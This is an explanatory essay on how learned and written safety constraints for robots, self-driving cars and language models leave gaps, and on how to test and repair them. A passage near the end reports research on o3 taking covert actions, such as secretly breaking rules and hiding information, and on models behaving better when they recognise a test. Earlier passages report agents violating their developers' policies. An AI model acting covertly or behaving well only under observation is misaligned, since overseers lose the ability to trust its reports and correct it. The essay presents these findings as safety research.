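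A random sample of the allowed situations is much less useful than a search that ranks them by reward. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including a dangerous one. The search will put a dangerous situation near the top if it has a high reward.

A warehouse worker who sees a picture of the robot waiting in the fire exit will probably recognise the problem at once, even if everyone forgot to list it. The same worker may miss a danger that isn't visible, such as a box slightly too heavy for its shelf. The search also returns only situations that the constraint allows, so it can't find over-restrictions. To find those, the engineers can reverse the search and inspect the situations with the highest cost.

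### Let people settle the disagreements

The last test is to apply the learned constraint and the written rules to the same situations and have people judge the cases where the two differ, since either may be wrong. A constraint that lets a car roll through a stop sign probably reflects a bad habit of the drivers in the data. But if it lets a car cross a solid line to get round a parked lorry, the drivers may have known of an exception that the written rule leaves out.

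Written rules for language models can also work against their own purpose. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked at an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm, which requires the model to step in when someone is in danger but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. Language models acting as judges marked several answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. A human reviewer would want to change the rule rather than the answers.

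Reviewers can also use disagreement to find unclear rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes having several language models apply the same written rules to real conversations. Where the results differ, the rules probably need revising. The models have to come from different companies, because related models share biases that may lead them to the same wrong answer.

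In the warehouse, this test misses any gap that the written rules and the learned constraint share. If neither covers the fire exit, they won't disagree about it, so no fire exit case will reach a reviewer.

### How much a clean record proves

The best possible result of a safety test is that nothing went wrong. Suppose each test has a probability $p$ of ending badly and the tests are independent. The chance that all $n$ tests go well is then about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np=\ln 20\approx 3$. A clean record therefore gives a 95% upper bound of

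$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests without a bad outcome, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be as high as 1 in 100. If it were any higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing none. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a company needs about 3 million tests without a bad outcome.

Tesla used a record of this kind in its application for European approval. Between June and November 2025, its drivers took cars with FSD around fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome 611 times. Each encounter with a listed feature, such as a crossing or a roundabout, counted as one test. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in over 230,000 tests, which gives an upper bound on the rate of such events of about 1.3 per 100,000 tests.

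That bound covers only the mix of situations on those routes. The results include 73,230 tests at intersections, where the bound is about 1 in 24,000, but only 169 U-turns, where it is 1 in 56. The testing ended in November, so $n$ is zero for January snowstorms and there is no bound. Tesla says the routes aren't meant to be representative and that it chose them to be unusually difficult. This makes the result more impressive, but only for the difficulties the routes contain.

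The tests weren't independent either, because the cars kept passing the same places. They drove the Barcelona route 184 times. If FSD can handle a particular crossing on the first visit, it will probably handle it on the 184th, so the later visits provide little evidence about crossings elsewhere. Each run had about 380 tests, so the six routes have roughly 2,000 different places in total. If FSD's failures depend entirely on the place, then $n$ is closer to 2,000 than to 230,000, and the bound rises to 1.5 dangerous places in 1,000, more than a hundred times as high. Even that bound assumes that the 2,000 places are a random sample of European roads.

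The same clean record also sounds much less reassuring when measured by distance. The cars met about ten listed features per kilometre. They covered around 22,900 km in total, which means at most one safety-critical event every 7,600 km.

A trained driver sat in every car and took over during 2,267 of the tests, or about once every 10 km. At stop signs, the driver took over in 7% of tests. Tesla counts takeovers as failed tests but not as safety-critical events, so the count of zero safety-critical events reflects the car and driver together. If one takeover in a hundred prevented a safety-critical event, FSD alone would have had about 23 such events, or one in every 10,000 tests, which is over seven times the bound.

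### Language models and their own rulebooks

Several developers publish long documents on how their language models should behave, so testers can compare a model's behavior with its own developer's rules without having to plant a constraint.

Ahmed and colleagues did this for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using each company's own model as the judge. By that measure, Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's followed OpenAI's 76% of the time, and Google's followed a set of rules from an earlier chatbot 64% of the time.

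In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied on 72% of 596 prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts were simple, everyday requests, and none were written to trick the model.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, ran a harsher test and got much worse results. They wrote four prompts for each rule, the last of which pressured the model to break it. GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the strictest rules in the Model Spec at least once. Claude Haiku broke 0% of the strictest rules in Anthropic's own document, and Claude Sonnet broke 9.1%.

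The 70.7% looks so bad partly because a rule counts as broken if the model fails just one of its four prompts. GPT-4o failed on 36% of the individual prompts. If those failures had been independent, it would have broken about 83% of the rules, so they must have clustered on particular rules. GPT-4o was also released long before the version of the Model Spec used in the test. On a smaller set of prompts, GPT-4o failed 41% of the time and the newer GPT-5.5 failed 32%.

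Haiku did not fail on any of the 88 prompts it was tested on, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 3/88, or 3.4%. Sonnet failed on 3 of 87 prompts, which is also 3.4%, so this test can't establish that Haiku is safer.

Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that the companies prohibit. They expect models to obey those rules most reliably, which is plausible, but the test therefore omits many of the rules about the most dangerous requests.

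The results depend heavily on which model judges the answers. When Rhodes and Singer had three models mark a sample of GPT-4o's answers, the share marked as violations ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, vary even more. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) tested 16 models and measured how often each did something that its own developer's usage policy forbids. The rates ranged from 2% for Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nine models did so in most of their runs.

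Some failures come from the rules themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Five OpenAI models all failed to comply clearly with the Model Spec on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of those where their answers differed most. If five models give very different answers and none of them clearly complies, the Model Spec may be impossible to follow for that request. It may also just be unclear, since each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers.

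Disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a fault in the rules. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that models may differ because of their training, and that a contradiction goes unnoticed if every model resolves it the same way. They instead searched the text of the Model Spec, splitting it into 405 rules and having a language model look for pairs that no answer could satisfy together. The model reported 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five.

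In one of the five, a user supplies code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code in return. Under one rule, the model should leave alone anything the user didn't ask it to change, and under another, the code it produces should run. The model can't follow both rules, because the code won't run unless it fixes the error.

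## Repairing the gaps

OpenAI can fix a contradiction in its Model Spec by editing a sentence. A gap in a learned constraint is harder to fix, because the data never included the missing requirement and there may be no text to edit. Engineers can keep the machine's behavior close to what they recorded, make it cautious where they have little data, ask people more questions, or write some of the rules down.

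### Staying close to the recordings

The most conservative remedy is to let the machine do only what the demonstrators did, or mixtures of it. Lindner and colleagues do this by drawing the smallest convex shape around the demonstrators' average behaviour. The proof that this is safe takes one line. Suppose a hidden constraint caps an average cost $J$ at $\xi$, and a new policy $\pi$ mixes the averages of $k$ safe demonstrators in proportions $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. Then

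$$J(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i J(\pi_i)\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\xi=\xi$$

The same line works for every hidden constraint at once, even those nobody has thought of, as long as each constraint caps a weighted sum of the chosen features. When engineers estimate the averages from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds only within a margin, and halving that margin takes about four times as many runs.

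The method kept the car safe when other drivers' behaviour changed. Lindner and colleagues learned constraints in a simulator with very defensive drivers and tested them among very aggressive ones. Policies copied directly from the demonstrators were unsafe in that test.

But the convex shape can forbid a lot of safe behaviour. Suppose behaviour is safe when each of two features stays between a minimum and a maximum, so safe behaviour fills a square, and each demonstrator's goals push them into a random corner. If the demonstrators have covered only three corners, the method forbids half the square. It takes about 8 demonstrators on average to cover all four. With ten features there are 1,024 corners, and covering them all takes about 7,700 on average.

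Baert and colleagues ran into this problem with rules they extracted from demonstrations. Rules learned from pushing a box were stricter than rules learned from driving to a goal. When a simulated robot had to drive to a goal under the box-pushing rules, its safety cost fell from 27.9 to 4.5, but its reward also fell, from 13.9 to 0.5. The goal-driving rules doubled the safety cost of pushing a box.

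Keeping a system close to recorded behavior also preserves the faults in that behavior. If most of the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, the learned constraint allows the system to do the same.

### Keeping rival explanations

A robot can be cautious without avoiding everything new if it tracks how likely each possible constraint is. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) describes how to infer a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single best guess.

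In the warehouse, ten recordings on the dry aisles made a ban on the fire exit only 1.05 times as likely as no ban. An engineer who initially gave the ban a 50% probability should raise it to 51%. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm leaves the exit off its list, but a robot that stores the 51% estimate can use it to assess the risk before a delivery to the yard. Let $H$ be the harm of breaking the rule. The exit shortens the trip by 3, so the shortcut is worth taking only if $0.51H<3$, or $H$ is below about 6. Blocking an escape route is surely worse than that, so the robot takes the longer route.

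However, the 51% comes almost entirely from the initial 50%. An engineer who started at 1% would end at 1.05%, and the robot would use the exit unless the harm exceeded about 286. The distribution accurately reflects how little the recordings show, but someone still has to choose a sensible starting probability and estimate the harm.

Part of that estimate can come from people's rankings. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer how severe each constraint is from users' rankings of groups of demonstrations, with larger margins between some groups than others. A robot can also update its belief about the constraints while it works. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2021), the robot balances performance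 against satisfying constraints that might exist, and replans as it gathers data.

### Are there enough demonstrations?

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that lets engineers choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The algorithm looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

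They explain the idea with the share of people who would judge a lane change safe. The algorithm represents its uncertainty about this share with a beta distribution, a standard way of describing an unknown proportion, and uses a cautious low estimate instead of the average. In a simplified version with $n$ similar demonstrations, all safe, the estimate at 90% confidence is

$$\phi^{*}=0.1^{1/(n+1)}$$

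This value is 0.10 with no similar demonstrations, 0.79 with 9 and 0.98 with 99. The method therefore treats unfamiliar behaviour as suspect at first and loosens the constraint as similar demonstrations accumulate. In the full method, a neural network compares each new run with the demonstrations to estimate how many are similar.

To find out whether they have enough demonstrations, the engineers also set a target for the reward. If the policy trained under the cautious constraint falls short of the target, they need to record more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level. On a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, the violation rate eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward was higher with more demonstrations. At 70% confidence, the rate fell below 30% on four of five simulated robots, all except a pendulum task on which every method did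 poorly.

A violation rate just under 30% would be alarming in a warehouse. Raising the confidence level lowers that rate, but also lowers the reward. The confidence is also only as reliable as the demonstrations, since a thousand recordings of drivers rolling through stop signs would raise the algorithm's confidence that doing so is safe. Zhang and colleagues point out that uncertainty-aware methods of this kind still need data from live practice, during which the robot may violate the constraint it is learning.

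### A map without lava

Hand-written rules can also be treated as incomplete evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think about it when she writes the robot's reward. On a new map, a robot that takes that reward literally may drive into lava.

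Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants on the maps she had in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the reward she wrote and $w^{*}$ is the one she really wants, the method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*})\propto e^{\beta V}$$

where $V$ is the average value, judged by $w^{*}$, of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces on her test map, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. On a map without lava, the value of lava makes no difference to behaviour. The robot should therefore conclude that it doesn't know what Alice thinks of lava, whatever number her reward happens to give it.

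The robot also needs to act on that uncertainty. Suppose lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and crossing it saves 2. A robot that plans for the average takes the shortcut, because the lava's average value is 0 and crossing still saves 2. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, because crossing could lose it 8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps that were 5% lava. The cautious robot largely avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a reward that explained behaviour planned on those labels, and work out how uncertain to be about that reward. Finding the reward is considerably easier when the designer's reward is based directly on the raw readings.

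The researchers acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid good ones, such as a giant pot of gold. In the warehouse, it might refuse to use a new ramp that the managers built for it. The researchers expected the solution to depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

### One question about the fire exit

Suppose the robot asks the managers whether it may use the fire exit for deliveries, and they say no. If managers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, the probability of a ban rises from 51% to 95%.

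Watching the operators would take about 600 more runs to provide as much evidence as the managers' answer, because each run that avoids the exit multiplies the odds of a ban by only 1.005. That figure depends on the model's prediction of how often operators would choose such a slow route if there were no ban. The managers' answer is informative whether or not the exit is a good route.

The wording of a question matters, though. A manager might say yes to "May I use the fire exit?" while thinking only of evacuations. People also have limited patience, so the robot should ask only what it needs to know. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, describes a method that aims to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

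For example, suppose the robot can reach the yard in three ways:

- through the fire exit and down a ramp
- through the fire exit and across a loading bay
- through a side door

If the managers forbid both the fire exit and the side door, the robot can conclude after two questions that it has no safe route, without asking about the ramp or the loading bay. But it can only ask about side effects that its designers included in its model.

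### New tasks and interventions

A robot can also ask for a demonstration instead of an answer, which helps when people know how to do something but can't describe the limit. As with the deliveries to the yard, the robot should choose a task on which the candidate constraints would lead to different behaviour.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) automates this choice. Its algorithm keeps a range of plausible boundaries for the forbidden area and finds a point where the boundary is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them is likely to touch the boundary near that point. After each demonstration, it updates this range and repeats the process.

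On a simulated quadcopter, the resulting constraint misclassified 0.8% of sampled positions, compared with 5.8% when the demonstrations had random starts and goals. Most of the improvement in such tests came near the edges of obstacles, where random demonstrations rarely go.

However, the demonstrator has to work close to danger. One of the algorithm's two search methods accepted starting points that, by its model's estimate, had only a 30% chance of being safe. That did no harm here because a program generated the demonstrations, but human operators would need to be able to refuse, and their refusals would also be informative.

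Another option is to let the robot work while a supervisor watches with a stop button. This reveals problems in the places the robot goes, which demonstrators may never have visited. For example, each time one of Tesla's safety drivers took over on the European test routes, the driver disagreed with the learned driving or didn't trust it.

A supervisor's interventions are ambiguous. If she presses a button to stop the robot two metres from a doorway, she may object to the doorway, the speed or something behind the robot. If she doesn't press it, the robot may be safe, or she may not have noticed the danger. The robot also has to get close to causing harm before she can react, so interventions are a poor way to learn about hazards that leave no time to press the button.

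### Writing rules on top of demonstrations

When people can state a requirement, the easiest remedy may be to add it to what the machine has learned. Innes and Ramamoorthy train a robot to minimize

$$\text{distance from the demonstration}+\eta\times\text{violation of the written rule}$$

where $\eta$ sets the importance of the rule. They translate rules in temporal logic into a number that is zero when the robot obeys and grows with the size of the violation. During training, a second program searches for nearby starting positions in which the robot would break the rule, and the robot learns from those as well.

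For the rule against tipping the cup too early, the violation score fell from 0.083 to 0.004. The robot's movements necessarily ended up further from the demonstration. It followed the rule by bringing the cup sooner to the area near the bowl, where tipping was acceptable, rather than by holding the cup steady for longer, as one might expect. That was harmless here, but it shows that a written rule can leave much of the robot's behavior unspecified.

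The method was much less successful with a speed limit in a simpler test, where the violation score fell only from 0.0098 to 0.0090. This is disappointing because the researchers had given a speed limit near fragile objects as an example of a rule worth adding. Since the rule is only a weighted term in the training objective, the robot can also break the limit to stay closer to the demonstration. A separate check that blocks forbidden actions would be stricter.

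### Letting people correct the learned rules

People can also work in the other direction, starting from the learned rules and correcting them. Baert and colleagues published the rules they extracted from recordings of German motorway traffic, and several of the faults are easy to spot:

- The car must not drive slower than 20.67 m/s, or 74 km/h. Braking to a halt behind a traffic jam would therefore break the rules.
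- The car must stay at least 18.83 metres from the car in front, whatever its speed. At 30 m/s, that is only about 0.6 seconds.
- In certain traffic, the car has to move one lane to the left. The researchers themselves call this rule debatable.

An engineer could correct the first two in minutes, while the same errors in a neural network might stay hidden until the car met a traffic jam. But even readable rules can be too complicated for anyone to check. The lane rule combines nine numerical comparisons, and the rules for a robot with 16 distance sensors are more complicated still. A reader also has to think of a missing rule to notice its absence, so this remedy is better at finding distortions and over-restrictions than omissions.

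### Principles for language models

Language models can learn directly from written rules. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles. They then replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a model's judgements based on those principles. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* trains a model to recall the relevant parts of a written policy and reason about them before answering.

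Teaching a model the reason for a constraint can help when the training examples fit several rules. A model that learns that refusals are meant to protect people from violence has a reason not to refuse every request containing the word "kill".

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 on principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so the true improvement may be smaller.

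Newer models also complied with the Model Spec more often than GPT-4o in OpenAI's 2026 tests, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on principles.

The more closely a model follows a text, the more damage the text's mistakes will do, such as the rule that made CPR instructions look like a violation and the pairs of rules that no answer could satisfy. Giving reasons for the rules may also help here, because a model given a rule's purpose has some chance of detecting when the rule defeats it.

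### Don't written rules have gaps too?

Written rules also have gaps, so it would be unfair to compare learned constraints with a perfect rulebook. People who write rules tend to forget what they do without thinking, such as keeping plates away from the edge of a counter or driving farther behind the car ahead in the rain. Learned constraints can include these habits because recordings of people contain many examples of them.

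Baert and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. In their motorway simulator, cars trained with the learned rules left the road and hit other vehicles less often than cars trained with a hand-designed reward, even though that reward penalised both. One plausible reason is that the designers penalised the accidents themselves, while the recordings also showed the distances that drivers keep to prevent them. The two kinds of car also differed in how the rules entered training, so the learned rules may not explain the whole difference.

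One repair is to combine the written rules with the learned constraint and forbid whatever either one forbids. Suppose the written rules miss 10 requirements out of 100 and the learned constraint misses 30. If the misses are independent, the combination misses about 3. But they probably aren't independent, because a danger that never arises at work is both absent from recordings and easy for the people writing the rules to forget. In the worst case, the combination still misses all 10.

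Combining written rules with a learned constraint also combines their over-restrictions. If the rules forbid 5% of safe behaviour and the constraint forbids 20%, together they forbid between 20% and 25%. Some of these restrictions may be dangerous, as when a car can't cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. I still think using both is usually better than using either alone, provided that people review the conflicts instead of automatically applying the stricter rule.

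### The hazard nobody thought of

Suppose the warehouse robot runs on lead-acid batteries, which can give off hydrogen while charging. The operators have always charged it in a large, airy hall, so nothing has ever gone wrong. The company then opens a second site, where the charger is in a small closed room.

The recordings contain no accident and no sign that anyone was avoiding one. No written rule covers the hazard because the managers didn't list it. The robot's model of the world doesn't include ventilation, so the robot doesn't ask about it. A probability distribution over constraints on position and speed doesn't help either, because the true constraint isn't one of them.

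A robot that stays close to its recordings might still avoid the danger. If its sensors distinguish the new room from the hall, it will refuse to charge there, even though nobody involved knows about the hydrogen. The managers may then find out why the room is different, or they may get annoyed and override the refusal. If the robot's state records only that it is "at the charger", the two rooms look the same to it and it will charge as usual.

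No remedy covers a hazard that nobody demonstrated, listed or thought to ask about, and that the machine doesn't detect as unusual. Starting a hazard analysis from losses such as fire makes people more likely to think of the battery, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

| Remedy | Gap it can close | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the demonstrations | Unrecorded hazards, even unknown ones | Forbids much safe behaviour | Unsafe demonstrations; features that hide the hazard |
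| Keep a probability for each constraint | Requirements the recordings leave open | More computation; needs starting beliefs and estimates of harm | The true constraint isn't among the candidates |
| Set a confidence level | Too few demonstrations | Lower reward or more recording | Confidence in demonstrators' bad habits |
| Treat a written reward as evidence | Situations the designer didn't consider | Avoids good novelties too | New hazards that look familiar |
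| Request demonstrations of new tasks | Rules that the old tasks never tested | Demonstrators' time; work close to danger | Nobody thinks of the revealing task |
| Ask people questions | Rules that behaviour doesn't reveal | People's time and patience | Wrong answers; questions nobody asks |
| Let a supervisor intervene | Errors in places the machine chooses to go | Constant attention; near misses | Hazards that are invisible or too fast |
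| Add written rules | Requirements people can state | Effort to formalise; conflicts with learned behaviour | Forgotten rules; unexpected ways of obeying |
| Extract readable rules for correction | Visible distortions and over-restrictions | Expert review | Missing rules; rules too complicated to check |
| Train language models on principles with reasons | Examples that fit several rules | Careful drafting and testing | Faults in the text; good behaviour only under test |
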